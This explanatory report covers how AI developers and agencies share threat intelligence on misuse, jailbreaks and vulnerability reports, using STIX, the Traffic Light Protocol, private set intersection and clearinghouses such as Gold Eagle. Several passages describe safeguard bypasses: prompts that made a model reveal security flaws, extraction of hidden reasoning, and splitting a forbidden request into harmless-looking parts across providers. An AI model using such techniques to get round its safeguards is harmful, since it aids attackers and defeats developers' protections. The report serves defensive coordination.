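The security argument is strongest when a campaign tries to copy a dangerous capability. Zhipu was trying to copy the cyber skills of US models, and a model with those skills but no safeguards could directly help attackers. The argument is much weaker when a company copies a chatbot's style for customer service. An exchange limited to campaigns that target cyber or biological capabilities would be easier to defend as a security measure than one that covered every customer who builds a competing product. The companies have not said which campaigns their exchange covers.

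### Direct notices between companies

A developer can also contact another company without going through the Forum, as OpenAI did over Kenya and Anthropic did in the dating-app case. A direct notice can cover any subject the two companies choose, including the fraud and propaganda that the Forum's categories seem to leave out, and can include details that concern only the recipient. But the sender has to work out which companies are affected, and any it overlooks won't get the notice.

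Companies do not always say whether they have told each other about a problem. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a series of prompts that made Anthropic's new model, Fable 5, reveal security flaws it should have withheld. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the findings to US officials, including the Treasury secretary. The government asked security experts to check the findings and then barred foreign users from Fable 5 and a second model, Mythos.

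Accounts differ on how much Anthropic knew at that point. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours that Friday trying to persuade the company to withdraw Fable 5 (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a national security threat, with no further details. By about 10 p.m., users had lost access to Fable 5.

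Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the Forum, but neither the press reports nor Anthropic's statement makes clear whether Amazon warned Anthropic first or used the Forum's channel. The published description of the agreement includes no requirement that a member tell the affected developer before telling a government. The nine permitted uses would not have applied either, because they cover information that a member receives from others, and Amazon made this discovery itself.

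Anthropic also disagreed about how serious the bypass was. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it said the technique had only given access to routine defensive work. It nevertheless trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. After redeploying the model, Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how severe a jailbreak is, and it published a draft scale it had worked on with partner companies.

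The Frontier Model Forum has since released its own scale in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores a bypass on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Executives from Amazon and Anthropic endorsed it. With such a scale, the two companies could at least have seen which part of the assessment they disagreed about.

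The framework is preliminary. The Forum is accepting comments until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on the ratings before then. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same bypass similar scores.

In September 2026, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had also been working on safety with two other Forum members, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, for several weeks. He gave no details, so it is unclear whether the three are sharing threat intelligence. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* cites a report by The Information that they are planning an industry standards body.

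## What must a report contain for another company to act on it?

A developer can warn another company directly or through the Forum. To act on the warning, the recipient needs to know which accounts to look for, how sure the sender is, and whether a ban would ruin somebody else's investigation. A message like "we banned a hacker who may also be using your model" includes none of this. Computer security teams have standard formats for these details, which work well for network addresses and malicious files but less well for conversations with an AI model.

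In the earlier example, an actor sends 30 suspicious requests to each of three developers and triggers no alarm. Suppose an analyst at Developer A notices the account anyway because the user pasted in code that another company's model seems to have written. Developer A now wants to warn Developers B and C.

### STIX, TAXII and MISP

Security teams commonly exchange threat intelligence in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a language maintained by the standards body OASIS. *STIX Version 2.1* (2021) defines a report as a graph, with objects as the points and relationships as the lines between them. Developer A could create an Indicator object containing the e-mail address behind the account, in a form that B's software can search for. A Campaign object would describe the activity as a whole, and an "indicates" relationship would connect the Indicator to it. An "attributed-to"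 relationship could then connect the campaign to a Threat Actor object. Each object and relationship can have its own confidence value, so A can show that it is almost certain about the address but much less certain about who is behind it.

STIX separates facts from interpretation. Objects called observables record facts such as an e-mail address, a user account or a network connection. Judgments about who was responsible and why go in a separate Campaign or Threat Actor object. If the reporting company has misjudged the user's purpose, the receiving company can discard the interpretation and keep the facts.

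B can answer with a Sighting, which records how often somebody has seen what A reported and between which dates. B can leave out sensitive details. A count of zero means that B looked and found nothing, which is useful to A because silence might only mean that nobody opened the message.

Only the company that created an object may revise or revoke it. If C finds out that the user is an authorised security tester, C can attach an Opinion object that disagrees with the report, but only A can withdraw it. Revocation is permanent, but OASIS does not specify what a recipient's software should do with revoked data. Unless the companies have agreed on a rule for handling it, B could keep blocking a customer after A has withdrawn the accusation.

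A companion protocol, TAXII, carries STIX data over the encrypted web protocol HTTPS. A server holds collections of reports, and recipients check it for new ones. *Introduction to TAXII*, also from OASIS, mentions channels that would push new reports to subscribers, but version 2.1 only reserves names for them. If B's software checks the server every hour, it receives A's warning within an hour of posting, probably less time than the analyst took to write it. The server's operator can also set up separate collections for different readers. The Forum could share distillation cases with three members and bypasses with all six.

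MISP is a free, open-source platform on which analysts write, store and compare such reports. An analyst creates an "event" and adds "attributes" such as addresses and file fingerprints. The platform automatically links events that contain the same attribute and warns about values that often cause false alarms, such as the address of a large public service. Each organisation can run its own server and choose whether an event stays there, goes to a named group or spreads to connected servers. MISP can import and export STIX, so the three developers wouldn't all have to use MISP. Users can also define templates for new kinds of records, so they could try out fields for AI misuse before anyone standardises them.

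### How sure is the sender?

In STIX, confidence is a number from 0 to 100. If the sender leaves it out, the confidence is unspecified, not zero. Many analysts prefer words, so the standard includes conversion tables. "Low" converts to 15, "medium" to 50, and "high" to 85. Numbers from 1 to 29 convert back to "low", 30 to 69 to "medium", and 70 to 100 to "high".

These conversions can distort a judgement as it passes through several products. According to *STIX 2.1 Common Properties*, EclecticIQ's threat intelligence software converts each confidence value to a word and exports the standard number for that word. It stores the original number but doesn't use or export it. If Developer A sends two reports with confidence values of 69 and 70, the software exports them as 50 and 85. A recipient that automatically suspends accounts with values above 80 would suspend the second user and not the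 first, although A considered the two cases almost equally strong. The software complies with the standard, so developers can't prevent this just by requiring STIX.

A single number also mixes up how reliable the source usually is with whether this particular information is true. Military intelligence services use the Admiralty code to grade the two separately. A letter rates the source, from A (completely reliable) to F (reliability cannot be judged). A number rates the information, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6 (truth cannot be judged).

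For example, an unknown researcher might send a developer a jailbreak that the developer reproduces in its own tests. The report is then F1, meaning a source whose reliability can't be judged and confirmed information, so the developer should fix the problem regardless of who sent it. A rating of 1 requires confirmation from a source that did not simply repeat the first report. A trusted security company's guess about which country an attacker works for might be B3, meaning a usually reliable source and possibly true information. That would justify further research, but not a public accusation.

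*Representing Admiralty Codes in STIX Without Giving Up Interoperability*, by the security software company dogesec, explains that STIX has a standard conversion for the number in the code but not for the letter. Information graded 1 gets a confidence value of 90, information graded 5 gets 10, and a 6 leaves the confidence field empty. A recipient can't tell whether an empty field means a 6 or the sender forgot to fill it in. One popular platform, OpenCTI, stores the letter in its own field, which other products may not be able to read. dogesec proposes separate labels for the letter and the number, so that 12 labels can express all 36 combinations and analysts can search for either half. The labels are an extension that each recipient would have to adopt.

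A third party can also add its own assessment. The *AIS Scoring Framework Used for Indicator Enrichment*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes a method for attaching opinion and confidence scores to shared indicators.

### What may the recipient do with it?

The Traffic Light Protocol sets how far recipients may pass information on. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from FIRST, the international association of incident response teams, defines four labels in version 2.0, one of which has a stricter variant. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and *TLP (Traffic Light Protocol)*, from Serbia's Office for IT and eGovernment, briefly explain the labels, as summarized below.

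| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the people who received it directly |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, and clients who need it to protect themselves |
| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone |

FIRST published version 2.0 of the Traffic Light Protocol in August 2022. CISA explains that the label CLEAR replaced WHITE, and that many organisations had already been using the AMBER+STRICT restriction informally.

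The difference between the two AMBER labels matters to AI developers because some of them have millions of customers. *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, from CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, defines "clients" narrowly, as people or entities that receive cybersecurity services from the organisation. An ordinary chatbot subscriber presumably doesn't count, but a business that buys security monitoring from Microsoft or Google would. "Organisation" is less clear, since CIRCL says it can include all the members of a sharing body. A sender who wants a report to stay within one company should name that company. Senders may also add their own limits, which INCIBE says recipients have to follow.

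The colours do not tell B whether it may ban the account. FIRST has a second scheme for this, the Information Exchange Policy, which OASIS's *STIX 2.1 IEP2.0 marking definition* translates into STIX. The sender chooses one of five rules:

- take no action
- contact the sender first
- take only actions that stay inside the recipient's own systems
- take external actions, but none that the attacker would see
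- take any action

Only the last rule clearly permits a ban, because the attacker can see it. Under the third rule, B could search its logs and watch the account. The policy also covers whether the recipient may notify victims, whether it may name the sender, and when the policy ends.

The policy has no field for the Forum's limits on training. A sender can write "safety use only, do not train general capabilities on this text" in a free-text marking, but software can't check whether the recipient complies. The policy's STIX version still uses the older colour labels, which don't include AMBER+STRICT, so a sender has to attach that label separately.

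### What is missing for AI misuse

Investigators can recognise a malicious file by its hash, a short string calculated from its contents. Every exact copy has the same hash, so a company can search millions of computers for it. A company can hash a conversation too, but changing a single character produces a completely different hash, so the hashes won't match when two people ask for the same attack code in different words.

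STIX 2.1 has 18 types of observable, including Windows registry keys and security certificates, but none for a prompt, a conversation or a model's refusal. Developer A could attach the whole conversation as an Artifact, an object that can hold any data, but Developer B would then have a customer's private text and still nothing it could search for reliably. Software can compare the meaning of texts by turning each one into a long list of numbers, but the companies would have to use the same software for their lists to be comparable. An attacker and somebody writing a course on security can also use similar wording.

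Intent is equally hard to record in a data field. A request for code that tries thousands of passwords on a login page may come from a criminal or from the security team that runs the page. To judge which is more likely, B needs to know what else the user asked for, what reason they gave, and whether the page's owner had agreed to the test. These details are also among the most private in the conversation, and privacy law may limit what A can share.

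An attacker can reword a safeguard bypass, so if B receives only the exact prompt, it can block that prompt and remain open to the next version. B needs a description of the method, such as the steps that Moonshot and DeepSeek used to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. It also needs to know which model versions the method worked on and how often it succeeded. If a bypass works once in 200 attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of seeing only failures, and may conclude that the report is false.

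Companies can add fields to STIX by publishing an extension definition. OASIS's *STIX Extension Definition Policy Version 1.0* (2025), a draft, describes the process, and the committee behind STIX decides which extensions enter its common repository. An extension for AI misuse would need at least these fields:

- the model and version, and whether the user reached it through an app, a programming interface or a reseller
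- what the user was trying to do, with evidence for and against a harmful purpose
- whether the model refused, helped partly or helped fully
- the steps of any bypass, with the number of attempts and successes

The Forum's draft jailbreak scale could provide a severity score. Each field would still require judgement, so two developers could fill in the same form differently.

### What MITRE ATLAS adds

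MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Industry Leaders Expand Threat-Informed Defense to AI-Enabled Systems* (2024) explains that the methods come from real attacks and realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups. MITRE modelled ATLAS on ATT&CK, its widely used catalogue of conventional hacking methods.

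ATLAS gives analysts at different companies a shared name for each technique, so they can count how often it occurs or find earlier cases with known countermeasures. But a name such as "LLM Jailbreak" covers thousands of different bypasses, so a developer can't repair a safeguard from the name alone.

MITRE also collects reports of AI incidents. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat-Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a report format, based on STIX 2.1, that covers the AI components involved, the affected system and its users, the attacker, and how the incident was detected. According to MITRE, anyone can submit a report through a public website, and a community of trusted contributors receives anonymised data. SecurityWeek reports that organisations that submit incidents are considered for membership, which gives them a reason to contribute.

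Anonymised incidents help a developer learn what kinds of attack to prepare for. They are less useful for finding a particular attacker, since B can't search its accounts for an address that MITRE has removed. The scheme has also focused on attacks against AI systems, whereas the actor in the example uses an AI system to attack other people.

In *Secure AI v2* (2025), MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense promised to add malicious uses of AI in cyberattacks to ATLAS and to speed up incident sharing. It also promised vulnerability reports that others can reproduce, which would help a developer decide whether a bypass reported by another company affects its own models. These goals do not include fraud or political propaganda.

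### A complete report

The following is an invented warning from Developer A to Developers B and C, dated 7 October 2026.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Observation | In September, one account sent 30 requests for code to test stolen passwords on the login pages of hospital suppliers. The model refused 21. The user registered as k.lane@mail.example and connected from 198.51.100.23. Four prompts contained code with comments typical of another company's model. |
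| Inference | The user is probably dividing the work between several developers. They could be a security tester with the suppliers' permission, but they never mentioned any. |
| Confidence | Observation: 95. Same user active elsewhere: 65. Criminal purpose: 60. |
| Source | Developer A's own logs. A hosting company also told A that one customer has used the network address since August (B3). |
| Handling rule | TLP:AMBER+STRICT. Until 21 October, take only actions that stay inside your own systems. |
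| Requested action | Search for both addresses and for similar requests since 1 August. By 12 October, reply with the number of matching accounts and requests, even if it is zero. If you see an attack about to happen, call A's duty analyst before acting. |
| Expiry date | Network address: 21 October 2026. E-mail address: 31 January 2027. Description of the method: 30 April 2027. |

If B and C each reply that they found 30 requests, A can add its own 30 and know the total is 90. Without the handling rule, B might ban the account immediately, and C would lose the chance to see what the user does next. The network address expires first because the hosting company may soon give it to a different customer, who would then look like the attacker.

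Most of these entries fit into STIX. The addresses become observables and indicators with an end date, the inference becomes a campaign, and the handling rule becomes a marking. STIX also has an object for recommended actions, and OASIS's *Incident Extension Suite* adds tasks that analysts can put in order. But the nature of the 30 requests, the 21 refusals and the comments in the code would go in a free-text description that an analyst can read, so B's software can't sort or search by those facts.

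### Comparing lists without revealing them

Developer A gave B and C one suspect's e-mail address. A might be less willing to share the addresses of 5,000 banned users. B has probably never dealt with most of them, some may be innocent, and B would learn who A's customers were.

A simple method is to send hashes of the addresses, which B compares with hashes of its own customers' addresses. Nobody can calculate an address directly from its hash, but B can guess addresses and check whether their hashes match. If B has a list of 5 billion leaked e-mail addresses and a computer that calculates a billion hashes a second, it can hash the whole list in five seconds and identify every banned user on it.

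Adding a secret phrase to each address before hashing keeps outsiders from doing this, but it doesn't stop B, which needs the phrase to make the comparison. The companies could also choose a hash designed to take a tenth of a second. The 5 billion guesses would then take one processor almost 16 years, or 1,000 processors about six days. But an honest recipient with 100 million customers would also need 116 days on one processor to hash its own list.

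Private set intersection solves more of the problem by letting two companies find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. One version relies on being able to raise a number to two powers in either order and get the same result. For example, (x³)⁵ and (x⁵)³ are both x¹⁵. The following example uses small numbers and keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23.

1. Both companies turn each address into a number with the same hash function. A's two addresses become 4 and 9, and B's become 9 and 13. They share the address that became 9, but neither knows this yet.
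2. A chooses a secret power, 3, and applies it to its numbers. It gets 18 and 16, and sends them to B.
3. B applies its own secret power, 5, to what it received. It gets 3 and 6, and returns them in the same order. It also applies its power to its own numbers and sends A the results, 8 and 4, in random order.
4. A applies its power to B's 8 and 4, and gets 6 and 18. It compares these with the 3 and 6 that B returned. The 6 appears in both pairs and came from A's second address, so A knows that B has this address too.

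B can no longer test its guesses in secret. It could hash a leaked address, but without A's power it can't tell whether the result matches anything A sent. With numbers this small, B could try every possible power, so real systems use numbers too large for anyone to do that.

The comparison takes a moderate amount of computing. If A has 5,000 addresses and B has 100 million, each company has to calculate about 100 million powers, which takes one processor around 83 minutes at 20,000 a second. B also has to send roughly 3.2 gigabytes if each result takes up 32 bytes. The Forum's six members would need 15 comparisons for every pair to check each other's lists. Lawyers and engineers at each company would have to approve the arrangement first.

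The method also has limits that more computing power can't remove. A learns which addresses match, but B learns only how many addresses A entered, so A still has to tell B whom to investigate. A could also cheat by entering millions of leaked addresses to find out which ones belong to B's customers. To limit this, the companies could agree on a maximum number of addresses, which B could check.

B must also choose which accounts to enter. If it enters only those that have triggered its alarm, the comparison will miss the actor who sent B 30 requests. If it enters every customer, A will learn whenever a banned user has an account with B, even if that account is harmless. B could instead enter everyone who has sent more than 20 suspicious requests, which would include this actor and leave out most customers.

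The match also has to be exact, except for differences the companies agree to ignore, such as capital letters. Somebody who registers with a different email address at each developer will not appear in the results. The companies could compare payment cards or telephone numbers in the same way, but the actor can change those too.

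## How can several organisations avoid investigating the same report twice?

Two companies that discover they have received the same report still have to decide which will investigate it. Computer security has coordination centres for this. CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University, collects reports of software flaws and connects the people who found them with the manufacturers who can fix them. In July 2026, the US government opened a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for the growing number of flaws that AI models find. AI developers could follow a similar procedure for safeguard bypasses and misuse cases, although duplicates are harder to recognise among these.

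### One case, one lead

Suppose that Developers A, B and C each use a model to search a popular open-source image library for flaws. All three models report that a malformed picture can crash it. Shared triage would then work like this:

1. All three companies send their reports to one intake point and fill in the same form. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Reporting Form* asks for the product and version, a technical description, the conditions an attacker needs, and how the reporter found the flaw. One form can describe several flaws in the same product, so an analyst may have to split it into separate cases.
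2. The clearinghouse gives each case a number that stays the same even if the title, the severity or the lead changes.
3. Software compares the new report with open and closed cases, and an analyst confirms the likely matches.
4. One company becomes the lead. Developer A has already reproduced the crash, so it takes the case, and B and C send it any further evidence they have.
5. The lead's claim has a time limit. If A posts no progress within three working days, for example, B may take over.
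6. A publishes its result to the other participants, including which version it tested, what it did and who has to make the repair.
7. New evidence reopens the case under its old number. C might later show that the picture can also make a computer run an attacker's commands, which is much worse than a crash.

The case number has to exist from the start. The usual public identifier for a software flaw is a number from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. Some flaws get one almost immediately, but others wait weeks or months, says Eylam Milner, whose company Echo assigns these numbers, in IT Pro's *CISA's CVE program shake-up* (2026). *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research policy, reports that CISA acknowledged in a directive that the list also has gaps. A clearinghouse therefore needs its own number, to which it can add the CVE number later.

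The time limit matters because the other companies stop looking once somebody has claimed a case. If the lead then forgets about it, nobody investigates, which is worse than three companies doing the same work. Coordinators already set time limits for manufacturers. For example, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* says the agency may publish a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact a manufacturer that doesn't respond. An investigator's claim should expire much sooner, since hackers can now use AI to build an attack on a newly discovered flaw within minutes, as Cybersecurity Dive reports.

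A lead can let the others involved in a case talk to each other directly. CERT/CC does this by putting the manufacturers and reporters into one shared space for each case. CERT/CC's *General Policy Questions* explains that this is faster than sending everything through a coordinator and should also make the information more accurate. In the example, the library's maintainers could ask C about its evidence without waiting for A to pass on the question.

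### What shared triage saves

Suppose three organisations each receive 200 reports, and 120 of them are common to all three. If each organisation works alone, they make 600 assessments in total. If they share their assessments, the 120 common reports are assessed only once and each organisation assesses its other 80, which makes 360.

| | Separate triage | Shared triage |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments | 600 | 360 |
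| Assessment time at two hours each | 1,200 hours | 720 hours |
| Matching time at ten minutes per report | none | 100 hours |
| Total | 1,200 hours | 820 hours |

Sharing removes 480 hours of assessment and adds 100 hours of matching, so the three organisations save 380 hours, or almost a third of their time.

The time saved depends on how many reports the organisations have in common and how long an assessment takes. Matching takes 100 hours and avoids two assessments, or four hours of work, for each common report, so it saves time overall only if there are more than 25 common reports. If AI tools reduced an assessment from two hours to 25 minutes, avoiding 240 assessments would save exactly the 100 hours that matching takes, so matching would also have to become faster to save any time.

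AI developers would save less time on safeguard bypasses, because each has to test a bypass on its own models. Suppose one of the two hours is spent understanding the method, which the lead can do for everyone, and the other is spent on local testing. Sharing then saves 240 hours on the 120 common reports, or 140 after subtracting the time spent on matching. Misuse cases are similar, because only B can search B's accounts.

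### When are two reports the same?

A good test of whether two reports describe the same software flaw is whether one repair would fix both problems. Suppose one researcher reports that a very long file name crashes a program, and another reports that a very long user name reveals passwords. The symptoms are different, but if both names pass through the same faulty line of code, the reports describe one flaw. Two reports of the same error message may also describe different flaws, which need repairs in different parts of the program.

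One flaw can also affect many products. If 40 manufacturers have copied the image library into their software, the clearinghouse needs one case for the flaw and 40 entries for the patches, because a single manufacturer can't close the case for everyone.

Safeguard bypasses are hard to match because they have no faulty line of code to compare, and two people may use completely different words for the same trick, such as dividing a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. A developer could instead compare how two bypasses respond to the same fix. Suppose each method succeeds in 40% of attempts, and a new classifier reduces the first to 2% but the second only to 35%. The second method still works, so the developer should keep that case open.

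Another developer's classifier might stop both methods, so that company would treat the two reports as one case while the first company treats them as two. A clearinghouse can handle this by linking the reports as members of one family, so that developers can share research into the method, and letting each developer record separately whether it has fixed the problems reported.

Two misuse reports can share an actor, method, target or campaign, but they often share only some of these. A criminal may write malware with one company's model and run a romance scam with another's. An analyst studying the criminal would combine the two cases, but the teams that warn victims would need them kept separate. The virologists' platform described earlier has the opposite problem, since merging everything from it would treat dozens of people with different projects as one user.

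In misuse cases, linking reports is usually safer than merging them. Each link should record what the reports have in common and how certain the analyst is. Two companies can then divide the work by task. For example, one could identify the people behind a payment card while the other analyses their malware.

### Wrong merges and second checks

Missing a duplicate wastes two hours in the example, but wrongly merging two reports can hide a serious flaw. Suppose the clearinghouse receives another report that a malformed picture crashes the image library, and merges it with the existing case. The lead finds that the picture in the original report only crashes the program, so it gives the repair a low priority. The new report concerns a different part of the library, where an attacker can take control of the computer, but nobody investigates it because it has been marked as a duplicate.

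The same can happen with people. If two accounts share a network address and the lead finds that the first belongs to a student, it may close the case without checking the second, which belongs to a thief.

A clearinghouse can limit the damage from mistaken merges by keeping each original report and letting its sender object. Before closing a case about a software flaw, it can also try the example attack from every merged report on the repaired program. If an attack still works, the report it came from needs its own case.

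In the calculation above, the organisations merge 240 reports into cases that somebody else is investigating. Suppose five of these merges are wrong. A 15-minute check of every merge takes 60 hours, and if it finds four of the five mistakes, that is 15 hours of checking for each mistake found. This is a reasonable use of time if the wrongly merged reports are likely to be serious. If most of them are false alarms, the organisations could check only merges that involve a possible takeover of a computer or another severe outcome.

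When companies investigate the same report separately, one can catch a real threat that another missed, and sharing the work removes this check. Suppose that 30 of the 120 common reports are real, and that an analyst wrongly dismisses one real report in ten. If three analysts work independently, the chance that all three dismiss the same real report is one in a thousand. If only the lead investigates each report, about three of the 30 real reports are wrongly dismissed.

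The organisations can restore some of that protection by having a second analyst assess the dismissed reports. If the lead correctly rejects all 90 false reports, it has dismissed 93 in total, including the three missing cases. Assessing all 93 again takes 186 hours and finds about 2.7 of those three cases, or one for every 69 hours. The total time is still 194 hours less than with separate triage.

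A second check is worth doing when missing a real case would do more harm than 69 hours of an analyst's time could prevent elsewhere. That is probably true of a flaw in hospital equipment but not of a crash in a drawing program. If one in five dismissed reports would be serious if true, the organisations could check only those again, which would take 38 hours for about 19 reports.

The second analyst shouldn't see the first verdict and should preferably use different tools. Two analysts who give the report to the same AI model may well get the same wrong answer. If the second analyst repeats half of the first one's mistakes, the full check finds only 1.5 of the missing cases, and each takes 124 hours to find.

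### Floods of AI-generated reports

The number of reports is growing quickly. SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports that the CVE list had gained more than 67,000 entries for the year by 18 September 2026, and cites a forecast of about 96,000 by the end of December. Submissions in the first quarter were about a third higher than a year earlier. Microsoft fixed nearly 1,000 flaws in its September update, about ten times the normal monthly number, and more than 1,400 in October. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that Microsoft attributes the increase to bug hunting with language models.

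Those figures count flaws accepted as real, but maintainers also have to read the reports that turn out to be wrong. The cURL project, which makes a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws at the end of January 2026 because so many submissions were worthless. Many of those seemed to come from AI tools. In July 2025, cURL's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's submissions described a genuine vulnerability.

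At that rate, a team has to read 20 reports to find one real flaw, which takes 40 hours at two hours each. Deduplication doesn't help if the 19 false reports describe different imaginary flaws. The team needs a way to reject them before a person has to read each one, for example by requiring an attack that a computer can run automatically. But a strict requirement might also exclude someone who has found a real flaw but can't build the attack.

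AI-generated reports have also become more convincing. Cian Heasley of the security company Acumen Cyber told IT Pro that AI is producing "more credible-looking reports that all need triaging". But Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, told Cybersecurity Dive that concern about validation is "probably a bit outdated" because organisations have become better at using Mythos and similar models to separate real flaws from invented ones. As false reports become rarer, the bigger problem will be handling several reports of the same real flaw and finding enough people to repair it.

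### Gold Eagle

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security". Section 2(d) gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse in consultation with other agencies, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). Companies do not have to take part. According to the law firm Steptoe (2026), the order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating the search for software flaws, finding and confirming them, and helping to decide which to repair first and distribute the patches.

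The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA. An official told CNN that the agencies wanted to avoid wasting resources on "fixing or scanning for the same vulnerabilities", and that a team of industry and government engineers was working on repairs. The White House declined to name the participating companies, according to Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*.

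Organisations can duplicate work before anyone writes a report, by scanning the same software. If A, B and C all search the image library, they pay for three searches and may send its maintainers three reports. They could avoid this by telling one another which version each is scanning and sharing the results. But different models can find different flaws, so a second search of an important library may be worthwhile, as a second check of a dismissed report can be.

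Gold Eagle receives reports through VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment), a web platform that researchers and manufacturers have used since 2020. CERT/CC hosted it and CISA sponsored it. An editor at the Carnegie Mellon institute that runs CERT/CC told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would use automation and AI to analyse and rank the reports before passing them to CERT/CC.

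In August, CISA said that Gold Eagle receives reports, confirms them and removes duplicates, and that reports that meet the requirements then become cases in VINCE, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026). Steptoe describes the opposite order, in which people report to VINCE, which refers the reports to Gold Eagle. Companies need to know which is correct, because sending the same report to both could create the duplicates that the clearinghouse is supposed to remove.

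According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, CISA tells people to continue using VINCE for "traditional vulnerability disclosure" and describes Gold Eagle as a way to handle AI-enabled reports at scale. This only partly settles which system to use, because a researcher who finds a flaw partly with AI and partly by hand could reasonably choose either. CISA already compared new reports with existing ones before Gold Eagle, so the new system mainly speeds this up. Gold Eagle's public descriptions do not appear to define when two reports are the same.

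On 17 September, CISA launched VINCE-NT, a new version of the platform that it hosts and manages itself. French (2026) reports in *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* that the new version has clearer reporting fields and automates more of the work of publishing advisories. Clearer fields should help match duplicate reports, since software can compare two version numbers more reliably than two long descriptions.

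After 17 November, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has to use VINCE-NT, although people may still contact CERT/CC through the old platform. According to *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (Poireault, 2026), CISA is moving only its active cases. It will therefore have to search the old records too if it is to recognise a flaw whose case was closed last year. It will also need to compare new cases with CERT/CC's, or the two organisations could each assign a lead to the same flaw.

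Gold Eagle's results are still unknown. At the launch, the White House (2026) said the clearinghouse had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive wrote that it was unclear how much value the programme would create. Since then, the government does not appear to have published how many reports have arrived, how many were duplicates or how many led to a patch.

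### Who repairs the flaws?

Katie Moussouris, who runs the consultancy Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws, doubts that finding flaws was ever the main problem. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, she argues that AI already reports flaws faster than people can confirm and fix them. She cites Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported, in which manufacturers and maintainers had patched 97 of nearly 1,600 valid ones, or about 6%. She also mentions a figure of 27 repairs that had not changed since 22 May, so the record may have been out of date.

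Triage also depends on funding for analysts. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC did not have the funding for enough analysts to run a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months for a person to look at them. VINCE-NT moves CISA's own cases to the agency itself, which will also need analysts. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security company Corridor, said in the same article that the government should restaff CISA instead of creating something new.

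Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security testing company Cobalt, partly supports the officials. He says in Infosecurity Magazine's *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* that duplicate scanning takes up time analysts could spend on repairs. Another practitioner quoted there, Krell, replies that coordination "does not create the engineers, maintenance windows or vendor resources" needed to install patches.

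Who is right depends on whether the same people read the reports and write the patches. The volunteers behind an open-source project often do both. If a patch takes ten hours, the 380 hours saved in the earlier example would be enough for 38 more patches. At a large company, the analysts who save time may not know how to repair the product, in which case the queue for its engineers stays as long as before. Officials say Gold Eagle has its own engineers but have not said how many.

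Moussouris also points out that Gold Eagle can only coordinate the organisations that join. Researchers elsewhere will keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. If one of the three organisations in the example stayed out, the other two would save 240 hours of assessment and spend 67 on matching, a net saving of 173 hours. That is less than half of what all three would save together, and maintainers would still receive the third organisation's reports separately.

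Companies may hesitate to join the clearinghouse. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said it was unclear what protection companies would get when they voluntarily report a flaw, especially one without a patch. Companies also have to trust the government to protect a central store of unpatched flaws. Officials were still building a secure way to distribute the information when they launched the clearinghouse, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

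Setting priorities is also difficult for a central body. Moussouris argues that a hospital, a bank and a government agency can't all fix flaws in the same order, because the same flaw may affect them differently. A clearinghouse can still tell them which flaws attackers are using. Microsoft has passed 4,000 CVE entries this year, but only 26 Microsoft flaws have entered CISA's catalogue of flaws known to be under attack, according to figures in Hackaday. A hospital could begin with the catalogued flaws that affect its own systems.

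Despite her criticism, Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse could be useful if it confirms reports, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. She advises Gold Eagle to start small and record how long patches take now, so it can later show whether it has helped.

### Athena and the other private clearinghouses

Three private efforts began around the same time as Gold Eagle. Chainguard created Athena, the Linux Foundation created Akrites, and IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat launched Lightwell. According to Moussouris, Athena organises findings, Akrites coordinates their disclosure and Lightwell sells repairs. She says Gold Eagle overlaps with all three.

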